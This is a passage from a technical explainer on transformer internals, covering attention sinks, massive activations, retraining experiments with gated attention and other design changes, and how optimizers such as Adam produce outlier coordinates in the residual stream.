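A match with the baseline also doesn't prove that the trained network's pattern has the same cause. Training could erase a pattern and then build a similar one for a different reason. Two different patterns could also get the same score, as the SAE latents did in the largest Pythia model. Examining the network during training would help with the first possibility, and a more specific measure, such as token entropy, would help with the second. Ablation can test whether the finished network uses the pattern, but researchers need a random baseline there too, because some causal methods produce convincing explanations of random networks.

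## Changing the architecture and retraining: attention sinks and massive activations

Researchers can test whether a task requires a regularity, and not only whether one finished network uses it, by changing one design choice, training a new network, and checking whether the regularity and the performance persist. They have done this most thoroughly for attention sinks and massive activations. They have also removed both from finished models, with very different results.

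### How researchers found them

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted language models to handle text of unlimited length. A model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token it reads or writes, so its memory use grows with the text. One way to save memory is to keep only the vectors for the most recent tokens, but when Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B on a long book, its perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and a value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

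Keeping the first four tokens along with the 1,020 most recent ones brought the perplexity down to 5.40. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was only 5.60, so the model needed tokens at the start of the text, but which tokens they were made little difference. In the similar Llama-2-7B, they found that nearly all layers directed much of their attention to the first token. They named such tokens attention sinks.

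The following year, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations. They count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear suddenly in the second of 32 layers, and attention concentrates on their tokens from the third layer onwards. Those tokens then add a nearly constant vector to every later token.

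### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives token *i* a query vector *q*ᵢ and compares it with the key *k*ⱼ of every token up to and including *i*. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)/Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ), where *s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. The weights add up to one, so the head must attend to some tokens even when none are relevant.

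Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first one scores 10 while the others score 0. The first token then gets 96% of the attention. If its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If one of the other tokens matches the query with a score of 15, that token gets 99% of the attention and the head becomes active. The sink therefore works like a threshold for activating the head. When nothing matches, deleting the first token would multiply each of the other 999 weights by 23, which helps explain why Llama-2-13B failed without it.

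*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. The head responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker that begins every text. The marker's value vector is the smallest of those measured in this head, and the apostrophe's is the largest.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax model to form a sink. In the task it analyses, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights cannot all be zero, so a one-layer model can approach zero error only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token whenever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do this at some position. Models trained with ReLU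 attention, whose weights can all be zero, solved the task without a sink, so the task alone does not require one.

### From spike to sink, step by step

The sink forms at the start of the text because every later token can attend to the first one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how massive activations draw attention to that token in Llama and Qwen models.

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this turns its vector towards a particular direction, *s*. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can follow a similar path because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

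2. An early feed-forward block amplifies that direction. In the coordinates that spike, its output is approximately λ(*s*·*x*)², where *x* is the block's normalized input and λ is very large. Because of the square, a token with a tenth of the alignment gets only a hundredth of the output. The spiking coordinates all respond to nearly the same *s*, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

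3. The residual stream carries the spike forward. Later blocks add values to these coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the spike.

4. Normalization turns the spike into a nearly constant vector. It replaces a vector *h* of *n* coordinates with √*n* *h*/‖*h*‖. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and its two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. Normalization reduces them to about 55 and −33, but it also shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. Almost everything that distinguished one first token from another disappears.

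5. Each head computes the token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key is also nearly constant. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys, and these heads develop a sink.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the spike in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalization before the feed-forward block also enlarges the first token more than others. They conclude that attention sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax. This is a reasonable conclusion about a trained model, but it leaves open whether a model could form sinks some other way.

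### Retraining with one change at a time

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one group of settings at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
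| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Input-dependent gate on each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
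| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich norm adds a second normalization at the end of each block to stop it from adding enormous values to the residual stream. In the QK version, the normalization at the start of an attention block applies only to the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a squashing function that acts on each coordinate separately, so a spike in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. Both designs nearly eliminated the spikes without raising perplexity, yet the sinks remained. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, but through some other mechanism. Massive activations are therefore only one way to make a sink, and Shi and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for transformers in general.

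The spikes can also remain when most of the sinks disappear. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues left the first 1,023 positions out of the training loss, the sink ratio fell to 13% while the largest spike grew tenfold. Because each can occur without much of the other, neither is simply a side effect of the other.

Replacing the feed-forward blocks tests the second step of the mechanism. The model with only attention blocks still developed smaller spikes by building them up over several layers. Models therefore do not develop spikes because of the feed-forward block, even though that is where the spikes arise in existing models.

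The result for head dimension is harder to interpret because the models also differed in quality. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys. As they increased the head dimension from 8 to 128, the sink ratio rose steadily, but perplexity also fell from 11.3 to 10.1. When they held the total number of dimensions fixed, comparing 512 heads of dimension 8 with 32 heads of dimension 128, the gap in perplexity shrank to 10.7 against 10.1, while the sink ratio still rose from 11% to 46%. This supports their explanation, but neither comparison shows that a model can lose its sinks without losing quality.

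Removing weight decay tripled the largest spike and made the model slightly worse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) continued training a small model from a point near the peak, with and without weight decay. With the learning rate held constant, the typical size of activations kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ here is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. The size of a spike is therefore weak evidence of how much the model needs it. The optimizer, Adam, may also be part of the reason particular coordinates stand out.

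### Gated attention

A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which gives the model a direct way to switch the head off. If the gate depends on the token's current vector *x*, the gated output is

σ(*Wx*) ⊙ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *W* holds learned weights, σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Gates of this kind removed nearly all the sinks and spikes in the 7-billion-weight models, and perplexity stayed the same.

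The fixed gates also apply learned multipliers to the attention output, but these do not change with the input, and the sink ratio stayed at 42%. With a gate that depended only on position, the ratio was 41%. The sinks disappeared only when the model had another way to switch heads on and off according to the context, as the threshold explanation predicts.

Gating also works at larger training scales. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Sun, Canziani and colleagues used. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released model Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has weaker sinks than other models and no activation above 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead has a learned term in the softmax that absorbs unneeded attention, and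 neither sinks nor massive activations appear on its real tokens.

Small differences in the table are less reliable, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only one value for each setting. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that three small models with the same design and data but different random seeds gave the first token 9%, 41% and 46% of their attention. When the loss covered only the answer to a question instead of every position, all three seeds gave it about 5%, and the models retrieved the answer about as often as before. A model that must make a prediction at every position has many more cases where a head has no useful information to contribute.

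### What sinks and spikes might do

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. They derive a limit on how much a small change to token *i* can affect the final vector of token *j*:

effect of *i* on *j* ≤ *C*ᴸ Σ (ᾱ₁ × ᾱ₂ × … × ᾱ₍L₎)

The sum runs over every route from *i* to *j* through the *L* layers. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step of the route, summed over heads, and *C* is a constant that depends on the layers. If a sink takes 90% of the attention, a step between two ordinary tokens carries about a tenth as much as it would without the sink, and a route with two such steps carries about a hundredth.

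Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they removed the start-of-text marker. But Gemma had always seen that marker in training, so the wider spread could also be a sign that the model malfunctions without it. They also found more sinks in larger models. Under a strict threshold, 46% of heads formed a sink in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. This fits their account, since deeper models mix more, but the two models also differ in width and number of heads.

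The evidence on context length is mixed. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, sinks were almost absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost the same sink ratio for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, which may mean the effect levels off early. Their models trained only on late positions are a more serious problem for the over-mixing account, because these models always had long contexts to mix, yet formed few sinks and predicted text as well as the baseline. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough.

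Qiu and colleagues propose a role for large values in general, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. Suppose a vector has one outlier of size *a*, and its other coordinates have a combined length *r*. After normalization, the other coordinates have length

√*n* *r*/√(*r*² + *a*²)

Raising *a* from zero to 3*r* cuts this to about a third. The model can therefore shrink the rest of the vector by raising one coordinate. Normalization layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the weight for the outlier's coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most others were near 1. The outlier then contributes little to the next block, as expected if its purpose is to rescale the other coordinates.

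Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion weights while capping the values in the residual stream. Training broke down with a cap of 100 or lower, but a model with gated attention could train even with a cap of 10, and its loss was only 0.003 higher than without a cap. Large values seem to matter for stable training mainly when the model has no gate. Qiu and colleagues conclude that outliers are not mere artifacts, but their experiments show that a model can train without the largest ones.

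Qiu and colleagues' results for DynamicTanh conflict with those of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose 7-billion-weight model performed no worse with it. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, which raised perplexity by about 29%. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest of the four rates they tried, and they compared it with a baseline trained at 0.0043. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard settings. DynamicTanh may therefore prevent training at high learning rates without making a model worse at low ones, though the experiments also differed in model size and data.

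Massive activations might also serve a function during training. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalization divides the gradient that reaches a vector by the vector's size, so a large spike reduces the gradient at the sink token. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) tests this by weakening the gradient that flows through the values. Massive activations became much smaller while the sinks remained. The same happened when the change affected only the gradients and left the forward pass unchanged, which strongly supports a role in training.

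McClendon and colleagues confirmed part of this account. They removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the vector's overall size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. The largest coordinate had no special effect, because the protection depends on the size of the whole vector.

These accounts can all be partly right, because a head that is switched off does not mix tokens, and the same spike could reduce gradients during training and supply a constant afterwards.

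### Removing them from finished models

Shi and colleagues weakened the first token in Qwen3-4B by zeroing some of its coordinates before each attention block, starting in the layer after the spike. They chose the coordinates with the largest normalization weights. Zeroing between 10% and 70% of the coordinates raised the average score on five tests slightly, from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9, but this also removes everything the attention blocks receive from the first token, so the drop could come from losing the sink, the token's other information, or both.

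When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned with the full mask in place, the score was 62.2. A model whose performance collapses after an ablation can therefore recover most of that performance with a little more training. This suggests that much of the damage came from the sudden change, not from an inability to do the tasks without the masked input.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) tested the link between spikes and sinks in three models by clamping the three coordinates with the largest activations to zero or to their median throughout the residual stream. Li also clamped three random coordinates as a control.

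| Model | Attention to the first token before | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The sink in Llama-3-8B depends on its massive activations, while the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia do not depend on these three coordinates. Yet the loss rose in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1. The massive activations in GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore matter for something other than drawing attention to the first token.

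Li attributes the difference between the models to their normalization and the way they encode position, but the models also differ in size and training data. The test used only eight text sequences. In the random control, clamping three coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18, so the damage depends on which coordinates are clamped. But it may come from the size of the change rather than the spikes' role, since setting a value of 2,000 to zero is a far larger change than zeroing an ordinary value.

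Redundancy can hide a spike's contribution, as it did with the surplus rotations in Schiffman's networks. In a partly trained Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that removing any one of the three main coordinates lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

Not every sink is important to the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that process images and text together, in which a few image tokens can draw much of the attention. At the layer where these sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the magnitude of the attention output. Removing them changed the attention map sharply but left the models' answers unchanged. The freed attention went mostly to the sink in the text, so the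 models still had a sink. In models that generate images from text, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that when sinks are suppressed, images still match their descriptions but look different.

### Used by one model, unnecessary in another

The experiments on finished models and on retrained ones are consistent. Finished models such as Llama-3-8B depend on their massive activations, but language modelling does not require them, as experiments with the small GPT-2 suggested and those with the retrained 7-billion-weight models confirmed. Language modelling does not require attention sinks either, at least by the quality measures used so far.

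Barbero and colleagues trained a model with 120 million weights on texts that always began with a special marker. Removing the marker from the input after training eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. But another model of the same size, trained without a fixed marker, had a loss of 2.70 and used whatever token came first as its sink.

Qiu and colleagues object to calling outliers artifacts because the network uses them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call outliers artifacts because of how they arise, so the two claims are compatible.

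### The same job in another form

Retraining can show that a model doesn't need a particular structure, but the new design may do the same job in a different way. For example, Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights and put a learned sink token at the start of every text. In their test of long texts, it reached a perplexity of 18.01 while keeping only that token and the most recent ones. An ordinary model needed to keep at least two initial tokens to come close. Without its sink token, however, the new model's perplexity was 1,235, so it still depended on a sink, which the change had moved to a known place.

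Large values can also move from activations into weights. Qiu and colleagues added a learned multiplier for each coordinate before normalization, which cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 640. In a larger model with the same change, one multiplier grew to 7.19. Part of the outlier was now in that weight, so a search through the residual stream would miss it.

The gated models probably fit this pattern too. They have no sinks, but they have a built-in way to switch heads off, so they are not evidence that a language model can work without any such mechanism. Researchers could test whether gates and sinks serve the same function by holding the gates open in a trained gated model. They would serve the same function if the loss rose much as it does when an ordinary model loses its sink, and if the gates normally closed in the same contexts in which ordinary heads attend to the first token.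 The claim that language modelling requires some way to silence a head would then be much better supported than the claim that it requires sinks.

A change of design also has effects besides the intended one. A drop in performance may therefore not be due to the missing structure, as the small heads and the DynamicTanh models illustrate. A new design may do worse because engineers tuned the learning rate and other settings for the old one. If performance holds up, researchers know this only for the measures they checked, and models with equal perplexity on ordinary text could still differ on long documents or rare tasks.

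The same attention pattern can serve different functions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast shared information to many tokens. The sink's value vector is close to zero only when the head is doing nothing. A gate can replace a sink that silences a head, but it cannot supply the shared information. Gated models given a separate pathway for that information had fewer broadcast-like sinks than models with gating alone.

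## Changing the optimizer: why some coordinates stand out

The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B always sit in the same two of its 4,096 coordinates. A model may need a large vector on its first token to switch attention heads off, but that vector could point in any direction. If a vector of length 2,000 pointed in a typical random direction, its coordinates would each be roughly 31 in size. On other tokens, a few coordinates are also consistently larger than the rest whatever the text, though the difference is smaller. The architecture only partly explains why large values concentrate in particular coordinates, so researchers have also retrained models with different optimizers.

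### Rotating the residual stream

Each block reads the residual stream through some weight matrices and writes to it through others. A feed-forward block, for example, computes *W*₂φ(*W*₁ norm(*h*)), where φ acts on each unit separately. Let *R* be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths, so that *R*ᵀ undoes *R*. Replace *h* with *Rh*, *W*₁ with *W*₁*R*ᵀ and *W*₂ with *RW*₂. The block now computes

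*RW*₂φ(*W*₁*R*ᵀ norm(*Rh*)) = *RW*₂φ(*W*₁*R*ᵀ*R* norm(*h*)) = *RW*₂φ(*W*₁ norm(*h*))

which is its old output, rotated. The same works for attention blocks. If the embeddings rotate too, and the final layer undoes the rotation, the network gives the same predictions for every text although every number in its residual stream has changed. The loss depends only on the predictions, so it gives the axes of the residual stream no special meaning.

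The first step requires norm(*Rh*) = *R* norm(*h*), which holds if normalization only rescales the vector. Most models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which breaks the symmetry. For example, gains of 2 and 1 stretch the first axis but not the second, so rotating before the stretch gives a different result from rotating after it. In a trained model, engineers can absorb the gains into *W*₁ and rotate what remains. But during training, the gains are separate weights tied to particular axes.

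In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why real models still have a privileged basis, meaning axes along which activations behave differently from arbitrary directions. Their model had 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached values above 6, far outside the usual range. They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the squared variance. The coordinates of a vector in a random direction resemble draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

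Replacing the separate gains with a single one did not reduce the outliers or harm the model. When Elhage and colleagues then rotated this trained model, its loss barely changed, so rounding errors were not giving the axes a special role in its predictions either.

### How Adam depends on the axes

If the rotation changes the weights *w* to *Rw*, their gradient *g* becomes *Rg*, and a step of gradient descent gives *Rw* − η*Rg* = *R*(*w* − η*g*). The rotated network therefore remains a rotated copy of the original throughout training. Initial weights usually come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, and weight decay shrinks all weights in the same proportion. Without separate gains, gradient descent is therefore no more likely to produce a large value along an axis than along any other direction.

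Most language models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam keeps a running average *m* of the weight's gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient, then changes the weight by −η*m*/(√*v* + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, its updates depend on the choice of axes.

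Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, *m* is the gradient and √*v* is the absolute value of each entry, so the step is proportional to (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0). Adam's step is then proportional to (1, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when rotated back. Adam moves in different directions in the two cases even though the loss and starting point are the same, while gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8) in both.

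The example shows that Adam can treat the axes specially, but not that it will produce a few very large coordinates. If anything, (1, 1) points further from the nearest axis than (3, 4) does.

### Retraining with other optimizers

Elhage and colleagues kept Adam but inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks during training. When every block used the same rotation, the outliers moved from the stream's coordinates to the ones the blocks computed in. When each block used a different rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Both models predicted text as well as an ordinary one. Large outliers therefore seem to build up only when the blocks share a set of axes, and they follow the axes in which Adam updates the weights. They attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally, since they had not tried another optimizer. A later blog post, *adam optimizer causes privileged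 basis in transformer*, reports that a model with 12 million weights had no privileged basis in its residual stream after training with gradient descent.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in more detail in *From Attention to Activation*. They built OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each weight matrix's gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They also tried a modified softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator, which lets a head give almost no attention to any token. The table shows results for models with 130 million weights.

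| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization gains | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One shared | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | Modified | One shared | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Modified | One shared | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent | Modified | One shared | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One shared | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One shared | 27.3 | 323 |
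| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 26.7 | 381 |

RMSProp also produced outliers and, like Adam, divides each weight's gradient by its typical size. Momentum averages recent gradients, so rotating the coordinates rotates its updates in the same way. The two gradient-descent models trained eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities can't be compared fairly with the rest. OrthoAdam is the better test because it removed the outliers with the same amount of training as Adam and almost the same perplexity. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0 without harming the model. Outliers also make models hard to compress. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578, but raised that of the model trained with both changes only from 13.3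 to 13.6.

The last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause. Separate gains bring the outliers back, as expected, because they break the network's rotation symmetry. The ordinary softmax also brings them back, which is more puzzling because it compares tokens rather than coordinates and preserves that symmetry. In a longer run with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. The remaining kurtosis therefore came mostly from the massive activation on the first token, and something besides Adam must have aligned that activation with an axis.

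In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also found several causes of outliers. Outliers still appeared under Adam when normalization had no gains. The researchers then trained models with 125 million weights using SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam along the axes of an older method, Shampoo, which derives them from correlations in the gradients. At the same learning rate, kurtosis fell from 61.4 with Adam to 5.1 with SOAP, and perplexity improved from 15.4 to 14.8. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table. Raising Adam's ε a thousandfold, which makes the step sizes more alike, lowered kurtosis to 43.6.

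Changing the architecture also reduced outliers. He et al. removed the usual normalization layers and made other changes to keep training stable. With these changes, kurtosis was 12.0 with Adam and 1.2 with SOAP, and neither model lost quality. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and separate step sizes, which explains why changing either one reduces outliers so much.

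The axes may still help Adam learn. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-weight transformer less well when all the weights are randomly rotated together. Rotating each layer separately does less harm. Rotating all the weights together mixes weights from different layers, so Adam can no longer adjust its steps to each layer. OrthoAdam rotates within each weight matrix, which may be why it harms training so little. Adam could therefore benefit from adjusting its steps separately for each layer without needing the particular coordinates of the residual stream.

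### The same symmetry in attention

Attention heads have a rotation symmetry of their own. A head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through the product *W*₍Q₎ᵀ*W*₍K₎, so rotating both matrices together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, used this symmetry to create "twins", two small transformers that initially compute the same function but whose query and key weights differ by a rotation. Singh trained both on the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh trained another pair that differed only by a tiny random change to the weights.

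After one step under Adam, the rotated twins had diverged by four orders of magnitude more than the control pair. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the twins stayed as close as the control pair. They also diverged under Muon, a newer optimizer, but so did the control pair, which suggests numerical error.

Rotating the coordinate axes does not change Muon's step, because Muon acts on the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix, setting them all to 1. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. Treated as a one-row matrix, the gradient (3, 4) has one singular value, 5, so Muon's step is proportional to (0.6, 0.8) whichever axes are used to compute it. Shampoo's step is also unaffected by rotating the axes, because Shampoo rescales the gradient with matrices that rotate along with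 it.

To see whether this affects what a model learns, Singh had nine optimizers reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one step size for all weights had average errors below those of Adam and four other optimizers that work coordinate by coordinate. Singh then interpolated between the two versions of Adam by replacing √*v* with

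(√*v*)^*p* *s*^(1−*p*)

where *s* is the square root of the average *v* over all weights. At *p* = 1 this is ordinary Adam, with an error of 0.570. As *p* fell to 0, the error fell steadily to 0.201.

Lowering *p* restores the rotational symmetry but also makes the step sizes equal, and either change could explain the improvement. Singh separated the two effects with a version that gives each row of a matrix its own step size. This version preserves the symmetry while keeping some differences in step size, and its error was 0.461. Breaking the symmetry therefore accounts for about 30% of the gap. Preserving the symmetry does not guarantee a good solution, since Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five problem sizes in a wider comparison. Adam with a single step size also needed about eight times as many steps as ordinary Adam.

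The SOAP results are more direct evidence about outliers in the residual stream than Singh's experiments, which concern the solution an optimizer finds. But Muon is also equivariant to rotations of the residual stream, so a model trained entirely with Muon should have fewer outliers along the stream's axes, unless separate gains reintroduce them.

### Large directions and large coordinates

Even if the optimizer creates outliers, they may still carry something the model learned. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) present evidence that they do in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. They calculated how large the singular values of an attention matrix would be if its entries were random, and classed anything larger as an outlier. Zeroing all 112,458 outliers in Mistral-7B lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings,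 from 81% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing as many smaller singular values as the model has outliers lowered accuracy only from 76% to 71%.

The comparison is poorly matched because it uses two different models and matches the number of singular values removed, not their size. The outliers make up about a third of Mistral's singular values and, in most of its attention matrices, well over half of their total squared size, so removing them destroys most of those matrices. Small singular values can also be vital. Zeroing 7,013 of them in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 66% to 25%, which is close to guessing. The experiment shows that Mistral depends on its large singular directions, but not that everything below the threshold is noise.

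Dewage and colleagues also found that a few residual-stream coordinates have unusually large weights in many layers. In LLaMA2-7B, one coordinate stands out in the attention output matrices of all 32 layers. They did not test the effect of removing these coordinates, so Li's experiment, in which clamping three outlier coordinates more than doubled the loss, is better evidence that finished models use such coordinates.

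These findings are compatible with the optimizer's role because a singular direction need not lie along an axis. Rotating the residual stream turns *W* into *WR*ᵀ, which has the same singular values. A rotated copy of Mistral would have no outlier coordinates, but it would still fail in the same way without those singular values. He and colleagues point to QuaRot, a compression method that removes outliers from finished models with such a rotation. A vector's alignment with an axis can therefore be an artifact even if the model needs the vector.

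An identity from He and colleagues makes the division clearer. Let *X* hold the vectors of *n* tokens with *d* coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared value is 1, and let *K* be their version of kurtosis. Then

*n*²*dK* + Σ₍i≠j₎ (*X*ᵀ*X*)ᵢⱼ² = Σ₍a,b₎ (*XX*ᵀ)₍ab₎²

The right side measures the size and similarity of the tokens' vectors, and rotating the residual stream does not change it. A large component shared by all the tokens makes both sides large. The axes determine only how the left side divides between *K*, which reflects a few large coordinates, and the second term, which reflects correlations between coordinates. In an Adam-trained model with 1.2 billion weights, *K* peaked at over 1,000 in the layer where tokens' vectors were most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8. The task and the architecture could therefore produce a shared component, and Adam could help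 place it on an axis.

*S2D* (2026) goes further, describing the dominant singular directions as meaningful but their extreme size as mostly a product of optimization. The evidence for the claim about size is weaker, because a rotation cannot change the size of a singular value. In Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-weight models, OrthoAdam reduced the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. But a rotation could spread a single value of 432 evenly over the 768 coordinates usual in a model of this size, leaving about 16 in each, without changing the vector's length. The smaller maximum therefore does not show that the vectors became shorter.

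### Neurons have a privileged basis by design

The hidden units of a feed-forward block, usually called neurons, differ from the coordinates of the residual stream because the function φ acts on each neuron separately. If φ replaces negative values with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which φ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes, so a general rotation of the neurons changes the function the block computes, although reordering them does not. After φ is applied, the block multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the results to the residual stream.

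A neuron is therefore a unit of computation by design, whichever optimizer trains it, but it isn't necessarily a unit of meaning. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to apparently unrelated things, such as one in a vision network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do.

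In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons were understandable all along. A neuron can add its output vector or subtract it, so Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Apparent mixtures of jobs often came from a neuron extending its role during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

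Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. The second choice matters a great deal, because with enough imagination people can connect almost any two things. Running the same audit on a random network would show how often people see a single job where training created none.

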